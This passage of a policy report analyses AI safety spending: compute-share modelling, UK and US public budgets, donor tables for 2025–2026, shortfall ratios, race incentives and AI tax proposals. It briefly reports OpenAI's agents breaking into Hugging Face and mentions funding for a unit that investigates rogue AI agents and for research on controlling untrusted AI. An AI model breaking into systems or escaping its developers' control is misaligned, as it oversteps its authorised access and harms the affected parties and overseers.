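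The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is. In the main case, a constant safety share of about 14.5% cuts the total H by 37%. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the same share cuts it by about 12%. The result also depends on the danger ending after the 18 months, for example because an advanced AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. If the danger instead continues from its final level and fades only as safety knowledge grows, the constant share leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

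The model doesn't determine the best share either. Gan chose the 11.5% limit on customers' losses as a policy setting, and a higher limit lowers the risk further. The table shows the remaining chance of catastrophe under the best schedules Gan found, from a starting chance of 75%.

| Services customers give up | Only customers give up compute | Both give it up, and customers can later use all freed compute | Both give it up, and customers can't use the freed compute |
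|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

Choosing among these rows requires a money value for the lost services, which the model doesn't provide, but the values used earlier allow a rough comparison. If the baseline risk is 1%, losing control would kill everyone, and safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the constant share would lower the risk by about 0.12 percentage points. That reduction is worth around $3.8 trillion to Americans at $10 million per life, so the constant share would pass a cost-benefit test unless two months of the lost AI services were worth more. This supports a larger share even at a modest risk, though the reduced productivity figure is still an assumption.

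### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

Taking compute from capability research delays new models, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new model, but it also means more months of exposure to the models already in use. The modelled delay is fairly short. If the company halved capability research's share of compute, it would finish about four months late, because research speed depends on the square root of the compute used and total compute keeps growing.

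Whether to take compute from customers or from capability research depends mostly on how much compute customers can use once the research ends. If they can immediately use what the research frees up, they lose a lot with every month it is delayed, so they lose less by giving up some compute now. If they can't, they lose little from a delay, and capability research should give up compute too. In the main case, taking compute from customers means a smaller loss if they can use at least 63.5% of all compute once the research is finished.

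At the 11.5% limit, however, the choice of source hardly affects safety. Cutting research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point, while moving safety work earlier lowers it by almost seven. The source matters more when the company devotes more of its compute to research. Above a research share of about 64%, the company gives up less by drawing on capability research, even if customers can use everything that research frees.

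Anthropic's research share may be above 64%, since at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%. Anthropic also says that demand has exceeded its capacity. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research, because Anthropic's customers already get less than they would buy.

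The AI Futures Project's proposed 70% minimum would give customers more compute than they have in Gan's reference case. Only capability research would lose compute.

The two also differ on timing. In Gan's schedules, safety work comes early, and so does most of any slowdown in capability research. The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown is most valuable late, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with alignment. In Gan's main case, a month of safety work achieves the same amount however capable the models are. He finds that the case for spending early can fail if safety research becomes more productive fast enough as models improve, but nobody has measured whether it will.

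A regulator might have to set a minimum share before learning any of this. Gan tests fixed shares against 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the best fixed share at the 11.5% limit leaves the chance of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest chance a fully informed regulator could achieve with a fixed share.

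In the other three, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Safety work that also speeds up capability research brings better models to customers sooner. Customers therefore lose less, and a regulator who knew this could require more safety work. When customers can use all the freed compute, learning whether safety work has this side effect would close the gap completely, but learning that safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.9 points.

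## What do governments, donors and universities spend?

Funders outside the AI companies spent about $520 million to $820 million on AI safety in 2025. The range for 2026 is wider, from about $680 million to $2.1 billion, mainly because donors planned or promised far more than their published grants add up to. Nobody keeps an official total, so these figures come from adding up separate budgets and grant lists.

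### Government budgets

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models and funds research on making them safe, appears to spend more on AI safety than any other government body compared here. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), allocated it £66 million for the financial year that ended in March 2026 and £60 million for each of the following four years. The ministry describes this as enough to maintain current operations, although £60 million will buy less each year as prices rise. The four-year total is about 0.4% of the ministry's research budget for that period.

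In October 2026 the Chancellor promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), doesn't specify how many years the money covers. If the period is three years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year.

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. Its backers, which include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, don't publish their individual contributions. Adding the whole fund to the institute's budget could therefore count some public money twice and would include company money.

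A second British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds speculative research in many fields. DSIT gave it £184 million for 2025/26. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which looks for mathematical guarantees of how AI systems will behave, has a total budget of £59 million. If that lasts four years, the programme costs about £15 million a year, and counting ARIA's full budget as safety spending would overstate the amount about twelvefold.

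Other governments spend less on their dedicated institutes, or mix safety with other work. For 2024, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre is helping the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA with AI Forge, a programme that offers awards of about $1.5 million for a year of university research on controlling and understanding AI. In 2024, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act but also promotes European AI, so only part of its budget is for safety. Japan set up its institute inside an existing technology agency, so its cost is hard to separate from the agency's other spending.

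The dollar figures below use the October 2026 exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million equals $161 million.

| Public money | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million ($89 million) | 2025/26 | Budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million ($81 million) a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned budget |
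| Addition to the same institute | £120 million ($161 million) | Not stated | Pledged in October 2026 |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million ($36 million) | Not stated | Pool of public, charitable and company money |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million ($79 million) | Whole programme | Planned budget |
| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | 2024 | Approved by Congress |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million (about $36 million) | Five years | Pledged in 2024 |

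DSIT warns that its budget figures are a guide and may not match what each body has spent by the end of the year.

### What donors give

Private donors spend several times as much as these public bodies. The funding platform Manifund tracks 13 funders, including itself, in its *AI safety funder bulletin*. Many of the figures in the November 2026 edition come from the funders' own pages, and others are labelled as estimates.

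| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Status of the 2026 figure | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Planned | All catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | Bulletin's estimate | AI, with some biology and cybersecurity |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target, since removed from its website | AI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | Planned | AI, animal welfare, democracy |
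| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million | Target, with over $60 million raised by August | AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Recommended grants | Mostly AI |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45 million | Expected from its first round | Mostly AI |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Estimate | AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate | AI safety programme only |
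| BlueDot Impact | Almost 0 | $11 million | $9 million granted by November | AI and biosecurity |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | $10 million | One year's share of a €50 million pledge | AI |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | $7 million given by November | Mostly AI |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1 million | $4 million | Estimate | AI |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | | |

On these figures, giving more than triples in a year. But by early November, published grants and announcements accounted for about a third of the $1.85 billion. The funders have probably given more than this, since several of them publish little about individual grants.

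Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, but its $1 billion covers biosecurity as well as AI. By mid-October its public database listed $241 million of 2026 grants from its main AI fund and $46 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. The database leaves out some of Coefficient's largest AI grants, including the $160 million for Resolution, $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that can't be trusted. If all three belong to 2026, they and the main AI fund's grants bring Coefficient's AI commitments to at least $481 million by mid-October.

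Its figure for 2025 is also uncertain. The bulletin's $409 million combines $324 million from the AI fund with $85 million from the general one, but Coefficient reports committing $351 million that year to technical safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient also adds grants to the database late and sometimes changes their date or category. Over two weeks in autumn 2026, the general fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million.

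The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may become the second-largest funder. In June 2026 it was completing grants of more than $130 million for what it calls AI resilience, which also covers biological defences, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. It had not published a list of those grants by 1 November. The foundation has announced $815 million across all its programmes, including medical research, and had paid out nearly $200 million in grants by late September.

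Announced plans can overstate or understate actual funding. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but it seems never to have provided the money and has removed the plan from its website. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14 million to $28 million but recommended $63 million.

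Some of this money is also counted twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes small grants of its own. If BlueDot passed $1 million of that on to researchers, a table of funders would count it as $2 million, but the researchers would have only $1 million to spend.

Some of the 13 rows also share the same donors. Coefficient's money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the other $34 million. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons.

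### Universities and research papers

University safety research is hard to add to these totals because donors and governments pay for much of it. Schmidt Sciences divided its $10 million for 2025 among 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each, and that money is already in the table. Universities also pay for professors, buildings and computers from their general budgets, and they rarely record how much of this supports work on AI safety.

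Counting papers gives a rough idea of the effort. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research papers between 2017 and 2022. The number of safety papers roughly quadrupled in that time, but AI research overall also grew quickly. The counts end before most of the recent growth in donations, so they can't show whether the extra money has raised safety's share.

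A 2% share of papers also doesn't mean 2% of the money, since projects differ widely in the compute they need. AI companies publish only part of their safety and capabilities research, so a count of papers leaves out much of the work at the organizations that spend the most. A broad definition of safety also includes papers on the reliability of ordinary systems, such as image classifiers, that have little to do with catastrophe.

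### China

The donor table contains no Chinese funders. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", although the country has 539 billionaires and many capable researchers who would like to do this work.

Part of the reason is that Chinese charity is small and mostly corporate. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, whereas individuals gave 67% of the American total. Most Chinese donations go to causes the state approves of, such as health and education. The 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so a private group that wanted to set its own agenda on AI risk would be in an awkward position.

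Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Another law from 2016 requires overseas non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities supervise them. Before the law, many Chinese non-profits got 80% to 90% of their money from abroad, but in the years after it they came to get about that share from domestic sources. ChinaTalk expects Beijing to keep restricting foreign money even if it accepts the case for reducing AI risk.

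Most of the work therefore takes place in state-backed institutions that also have other jobs. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme but also develops its own models. It produces about a tenth of the papers in the consultancy Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier-safety research. China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, CnAISDA, is a network of staff from Tsinghua University and other institutions, and it has no separate budget.

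There is also a commercial market for help with AI safety regulation. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a government list that a company must get onto before it can launch a public AI product in China. The list had more than 6,000 approved companies in early 2026, and vendors sell help with the application. This is safety spending in the broad sense, but much of it pays for paperwork and has little to do with extinction.

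The totals below include no spending by China because its safety work has no separate published budget. China certainly spends something, so leaving it out overstates the West's share of the world total.

### Low and high totals

The low total includes grants and budgets with a published amount for AI, and excludes estimates and totals that mix AI with other causes. Longview expects 2026 to be a bigger year than 2025 but has published no result, so its 2025 figure is used for both years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 figure is the roughly $29 million that went to AI, and its 2026 figure assumes the same share.

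The high total includes the funders' planned spending in full, along with their spending on other catastrophic risks, and is not adjusted for double counting. For 2025, it includes Longview's $75 million for all causes and an assumed $20 million for Astralis, which gave out about $30 million in its first 18 months. It also includes $100 million a year for the United States, Canada, the EU, Japan and all other governments, which is a generous guess given the budgets above.

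| Millions of dollars | 2025, low | 2025, high | 2026, low | 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 324 | 409 | 481 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 75 | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29 | 35 | 55 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
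| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 0 | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Smaller donors | 8 | 14 | 1 | 33 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 89 | 89 | 81 | 81 |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Other governments | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 520 | 817 | 678 | 2,053 |

The smaller donors in 2025 include the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit that lists $7 million of grants for that year.

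The low figure for 2026 is almost certainly too low, because it includes no spending by the OpenAI Foundation, Astralis or any government outside Britain. The high figure would be right only if every funder met its target and Coefficient spent its entire $1 billion on AI. The donors' part of the 2025 range, $431 million to $608 million, fits reasonably well with ChinaTalk's own estimate that Western philanthropy gives AI safety $250 million to $600 million a year.

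These figures mostly count money in the year a funder commits it. A two-year grant of $70 million counts in full in its first year, even if the recipient spends $35 million each year. When commitments are growing quickly, spending lags behind them, so research groups probably spent less in 2026 than the table shows.

Older funding totals still circulate. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, published by Stephen McAleese in 2023 and later updated, put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $336 million since 2017. The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* repeats that figure in 2026 as if it were current, and estimates that it makes up 30% to 40% of all funding on record. Over seven years, that total averages $48 million a year. Coefficient's main AI fund gave almost as much in 2025 alone as Open Philanthropy, its predecessor, gave in those seven years. The older figure therefore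 makes the field look much smaller than it is.

Manifund's Trace database lists $3.5 billion of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders, with grants dating back to 2007. Because this is a running total, comparing it with a recommended yearly budget would overstate annual spending.

### How the definition changes the total

Political spending is the smallest of the possible additions. AI safety groups and individual donors have spent $48 million on American candidates in the 2026 election cycle, or $24 million a year over two years, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). This money could plausibly count as governance spending, since the donors want laws that restrain AI developers. But some of it only offsets spending by opponents such as Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by technology executives and investors, which still had more than $31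 million in mid-2026.

The British budget included £359 million (about $480 million) for three other security items, about three times the £120 million it added for the AI Security Institute. The largest was £165 million for detecting biological threats, partly with the help of AI, and for developing medical countermeasures. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £154 million for cyber defences and £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue. There is a good case for counting the rogue-agent unit in the narrow total. Most of the cyber money also protects against ordinary hackers, and the country would need much of it even if AI posed no risk of extinction.

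Defence is the largest category of spending, larger than all the others combined. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports a search of US federal contracts for the term "artificial intelligence", which found $7.2 billion committed between September 2023 and March 2026, or about $2.9 billion a year. If the government used every option in those contracts, they would be worth $91.8 billion, 98.9% of it for the Department of Defense. The contracts pay for AI that the government wants to use. Some presumably include testing and reliability work, but the contract data don't list that work separately.

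The table adds these amounts to the low total for 2026.

| Definition | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants and the UK institute | – | $0.68 billion |
| Plus political campaigns | $0.02 billion | $0.70 billion |
| Plus British biological, cyber and rogue-agent defences | $0.48 billion | $1.18 billion |
| Plus US federal AI contracts | $2.9 billion | $4.1 billion |

The British money is a pledge for an unstated number of years, so counting all of it in 2026 overstates that row's figure. The widest definition still gives six times the narrow figure, though it adds no researchers working on catastrophic risk. Including general reliability work would raise the total further, since every bank or hospital that checks an AI product for errors is in some sense paying for safety, but there is no sensible way to add up what they spend.

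### The money from Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the issue price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Together these sums are about 90 times the high estimate for all safety spending outside companies in 2026.

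Very little of this is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The News' *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that the fund still needed shareholder approval and operating rules when Anthropic announced it in October. The pledges are also in shares, whose price can change quickly. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the same founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, because Anthropic was then worth $380 billion. A return to that valuation would reduce the current figure by about three-quarters.

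No one has promised the money to AI safety either. As examples of what its fund could support, Anthropic gave large donations to traditional charities and payments to particular groups of people, possibly in response to AI's effect on jobs, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The fund can't pay for lobbying or political campaigns, which rules out some of the governance work that safety groups do. At least one co-founder plans to donate to a savings programme for American children, and charities working on poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for gifts.

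Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). If even 1% of that went to AI safety, it would come to $400 million a year, about what Coefficient's two funds gave in 2025.

It would also make groups that check AI companies more dependent on those companies' value. Stan points out that Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, relies on Coefficient, and that Coefficient's future growth depends partly on the AI listings. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has noted that its employees could become major donors to the kind of non-profit that reviews its safety claims. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient, also reports the worry that such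 donors will avoid groups that want to stop or slow AI development.

Some funders have tried to limit this conflict of interest. When Coefficient invests in AI safety companies, it and Moskovitz's foundation by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so neither profits from policies it supports. Astralis refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees, so it also forgoes much of the new wealth.

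## Does current spending fall short, and by how much?

The shortfall depends on which recommendation one accepts and whose spending one counts. Funders outside the AI companies committed at least $0.68 billion in 2026. A generous world total is about $5 billion a year, which is the high estimate for those funders ($2.05 billion) plus $1 billion each for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The $1 billion is a rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute, and nobody outside the other two companies knows whether they spend as much. The total excludes salaries at all three companies.

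### The ratios

The table divides each recommendation by the low and the generous totals.

| Recommendation | Dollars a year | Multiple of $0.68 billion | Multiple of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's central case, counting ten years of cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shulman and Thornley's AI items | $1 billion | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Doubling curve with cautious values | $19 billion | 28 | 4 |
| A third of 1% of US GDP | $100 billion | 150 | 20 |
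| 1% of US GDP | $310 billion | 460 | 60 |
| Average of Jones's simulations, 8.1% of GDP | $2.5 trillion | 3,700 | 500 |
| Jones's central case as published, 15.8% of GDP | $4.9 trillion | 7,200 | 980 |

Jones's central case produces either the largest shortfall in the table or none, depending on whether the calculation counts one year of cost or ten.

The world already spends about the $1 billion that Shulman and Thornley recommend, but their recommendation was for the US government, which spends far less. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), received $55 million for all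 its AI research, including CAISI's share, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. These budgets are 1% and 5.5% of the recommended amount, though they leave out other agencies' awards to universities. Private donors make up most of the difference.

The proposal that a third of AI research and development go to safety and ethical use implies a smaller gap. For Anthropic, the only company that has published its safety share, a third would be about $5.4 billion a year, compared with the roughly $1 billion estimated earlier.

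Growiec and Prettner find "an alarming underinvestment in AI safety and AI alignment research". Using a sceptic's probabilities, the planner in their model would pay up to about $27 billion a year for the United States, which is 40 times the low total for current spending and five times the generous one. That figure is only an upper limit on worthwhile spending.

### Is the shortfall more than a thousandfold?

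The October 2025 post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* compares a recommended $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year with worldwide spending of "just over $100m" in 2024. The recommended amount is 3,000 to 15,000 times what was spent.

Both figures have problems. The post gives Jones's range as 1% to 8% of GDP, but if 1% is $290 billion, 8% is $2.3 trillion. The post also cites no source for its $100 million figure. Funders outside the AI companies spent about $520 million to $820 million in 2025, so 1% of GDP was about 350 to 560 times their spending, and 8% was about 2,800 to 4,400 times. Including the companies' own safety spending would lower these ratios.

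The claim therefore holds only if the recommendation is at least 2% or 3% of GDP and the spending total excludes the companies. With all ten years of cost included, Jones's model gives a recommendation of at most about $670 billion a year at a 1% risk, however effective safety work is. That is just under 1,000 times the low total for 2026 and about 130 times the high one. A claim that spending is too low by a factor of 100 or more is defensible for someone who accepts the 1% benchmark, but a factor of more than 1,000 is hard to defend.

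### Spending on other dangers

Budgets for other rare or severe dangers show what governments will pay for. The figures below are approximate American budgets, mostly from fiscal 2024.

| Danger | Annual budget | What the money covers | Estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | $0.9 billion | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The regulator's benchmark is core damage less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation |
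| Air crashes | $1.7 billion | The Federal Aviation Administration's safety office | 67 deaths in January 2025, in the first major US airline crash since 2009 |
| Pandemics | $2.8 billion | Development and stockpiling of vaccines and drugs | About 1% a year for one as bad as Covid-19 |
| Asteroids | $0.3 billion (2025 request) | NASA's planetary defence | 2.4 in a million a year for a strike fatal to much or all of the country |
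| AI catastrophe | $0.01 billion (2026) | CAISI | 0.05% to 10% per decade, depending on the forecaster |

The nuclear regulator has about 90 times CAISI's budget. But AI is not the only risk with a low budget. Excluding the pathogen-monitoring network, the biological defences Shulman and Thornley propose would cost $17.6 billion a year, about six times the pandemic budget in the table.

Dividing spending by expected deaths gives a rough measure of priority. Chevalier's estimate of the asteroid risk implies about 800 expected American deaths in an average year, so NASA's request comes to about $340,000 per expected death. For AI, the superforecasters' estimate implies about 16,500 expected American deaths a year. The generous $5 billion total comes to about $300,000 per expected death, close to the asteroid figure, while CAISI's budget alone comes to about $600. Jones's 1% per decade implies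 330,000 expected deaths a year, and even the $5 billion comes to only $15,000 per expected death. Someone who trusts the superforecasters and counts private money can therefore reasonably deny that society neglects AI risk compared with asteroid risk.

These comparisons can't show what the next dollar would achieve. Astronomers need much less money once they have found most of the large asteroids, whereas AI developers keep building new models. A regulator's budget also leaves out what the industry spends on safety, such as reactor containment buildings and airline maintenance, and that spending is part of the reason accident rates are low. The asteroid probability rests on much firmer evidence than the AI probabilities.

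### Why companies and countries would spend too little

Economists would expect a shortfall even if every company believed the warnings, because safety work mostly benefits people who don't pay for it.

Suppose two AI companies are each worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would destroy both. Each can pay $150 million for a safety programme that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The programme is worth 0.01% of $1 trillion, or $100 million, to each company, whichever one pays for it. The table shows the first company's gain or loss.

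| | Rival pays for a programme | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays for a programme | Gains $50 million | Loses $50 million |
| Company doesn't | Gains $100 million | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $50 million better off not paying. The rival faces the same choice, so neither pays, although both would gain if both did.

An agreement between the companies would solve only a small part of the problem. Together they would pay up to $200 million to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points, but that reduction is worth about $330 billion to Americans at $10 million per life. The companies would still turn down any safety measure that achieved it at a cost between those two figures.

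The example also shows why companies do some safety work voluntarily. Either company alone would pay up to $100 million for the reduction, and NunoSempere's median estimate for past safety research was $27 million. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to buy only the cheapest safety work.

Delay makes the problem worse. If the programme delays a new model and $500 million of profit moves to the rival, the company's cost rises from $150 million to $650 million. For society, most of that extra $500 million is a transfer between companies rather than a loss.

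*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government help. In the model, each company chooses how fast to advance its capability, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety advances at a fixed rate slower than full speed. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. The companies ignore harm to anyone else.

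The outcome depends on the hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time. (Because the hazard can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.) Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The two thresholds are

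(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Below the first threshold, the companies race. Above the second, a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so an endless race is no longer stable. Between the two, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.

Their worked example sets g at ½, α at 2 and β at 1, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1, and uses a hazard of 0.9. A company with a small lead gets 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit if it races at once. If it slows down until its rival catches up and then races, it gets 0.3396, about 1.5% less, because the rival never slows. By the model's formulas, if the companies start level with each other and with safety, each gets 0.40 when both always keep to the safe pace, 16% more than from racing.

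The first threshold is the extra profit growth that both companies get from racing. If racing adds 20 percentage points a year to their profit growth, they race unless the hazard is at least 20% a year. Jones's 1% over a decade is about 0.1% a year, and even Hubinger's 10% is about 1% a year. At probabilities like these, the model predicts a race unless racing adds very little to profit growth.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, so public money for safety research could help in a way that Jones's model leaves out. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds if it can hide new capabilities until release. But Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety progress as given, and nobody in their model pays for research, so the model is more useful for explaining why companies rush than how much they spend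 on safety.

Countries have a similar reason to leave the work to others. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, so a US programme that lowers the risk of extinction mostly protects foreigners. Yet Britain, with less than 1% of the world's people, runs the best-funded public institute among those compared here, so national self-interest doesn't explain all government spending on AI safety.

### The case against a shortfall

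Whether the risk is too small to justify more spending, as some critics think, depends on the risk estimate. At the superforecasters' estimate and $10 million per life, an extra $1 billion a year for ten years is worth its cost if it removes about 0.6% of the risk. At Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%, spread over a century, the same money would have to remove at least 30% of the risk. LeCun can therefore consistently oppose the extra spending, but someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate would also need a reason to think safety work is ineffective to oppose it.

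Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using such probabilities in policy is stronger against large budgets. Spending $1 billion a year costs each American about $3, whereas spending 1% of GDP, or $310 billion, costs each about $940. The usual reply is right that a government can't avoid making a judgement, since keeping CAISI's budget at $10 million also reflects a view of how much the danger matters. But that gives no reason to prefer $310 billion to $1 billion.

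In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose spending on resilience instead. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They favour measures that help however AI develops, such as stronger cyber and biological defences, monitoring of how people use AI, and research that reduces uncertainty about its risks. For example, a better system for detecting new diseases is useful whether a pathogen comes from nature, a laboratory or someone who made it with a chatbot's help.

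This is a good argument about what to buy first, and Shulman and Thornley's list is largely consistent with it, since more than nine-tenths of the money goes to biological defences. It is a weaker argument against alignment research, because disease surveillance would do little about an AI system that escapes its developer's control without releasing a pathogen. Both kinds of work can also pass a cost-benefit test, because a few billion dollars a year is too small a share of GDP for one to crowd out the other, though a donor with a fixed sum faces a harder choice.

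Another objection is that the same money would save more lives now. A reader of the post on orders of magnitude pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly a two-thousandth of the $10 million per life that Jones uses. The post's author replied that Jones was addressing American policymakers, who use their own standard figures to value American lives.

The reply works for a government, because an American agency that applied the $5,000 standard to everything would have to abandon most road safety spending, where officials accept up to $14.2 million per death prevented. It doesn't work for a donor who values everyone equally. Reducing extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points would save an expected 800,000 of 8 billion lives. Saving that many through health charities, at $5,000 each, would cost $4 billion. Safety research would cost about $34 per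 life saved at NunoSempere's median of $27 million, and more than $1 million per life at Jones's $0.9 trillion.

Without giving any weight to future generations, the objection therefore holds only if safety work costs more than about $4 billion per 0.01 points. Published guesses of that cost range from below to above this figure. The reader also noted that health charities would eventually run out of such cheap opportunities, which would favour AI safety at larger budgets.

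### Taxes on chips, tokens and companies

Jones ends the March 2025 version of his paper by asking whether to tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and use the revenue for safety research. He doesn't propose a rate. A 1% tax on $100 billion of chip sales would raise about $1 billion if sales didn't fall, enough to fund Shulman and Thornley's AI items. Raising 1% of GDP from the same sales would require a 310% tax, which would eliminate most of them.

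A chip tax would also make compute more expensive, which would slow capability research a little and charge AI companies for some of the risk they create. But hospitals and safety researchers would pay the same tax on their chips. A refund for safety work would help, although officials would have to decide what qualifies. Buyers could also move their data centres abroad unless other countries adopted similar taxes.

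A tax on profits would raise little from the companies building the most advanced models. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and pay no federal corporate income tax. The catalogue includes taxes on computer equipment, on AI companies' revenue, and on tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process). Its stated aims include raising revenue, discouraging layoffs and checking concentrations of power, but not funding safety research.

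The bills in Congress have similar priorities. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes plans to spread the wealth of the AI boom, including an excise tax on data centres' energy use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal whose revenue would go to housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger measure, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make AI companies with at least $200 million in annual gross receipts hand over half their stock (Reason, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, 2026). Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion, and the bill would pay out 5% of its average value each year, or $350 billion. That is more than 1% of GDP, but it would go to residents as payments of about $1,000 each.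 Reason, which opposes the bill, points out that it would probably lower the companies' value and therefore the fund's size. The government would also get votes on the companies' boards, which it could use to demand more safety work without spending any of the fund.

### Required shares and public budgets

A required safety spending share would make each company pay for its own safety work, in an amount that grows with the company. It would also reduce the competitive penalty for safety spending, because rivals would face the same rule. Gan notes that chip monitoring can verify rules on large training runs and that cloud providers can tell training from customer use. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder.

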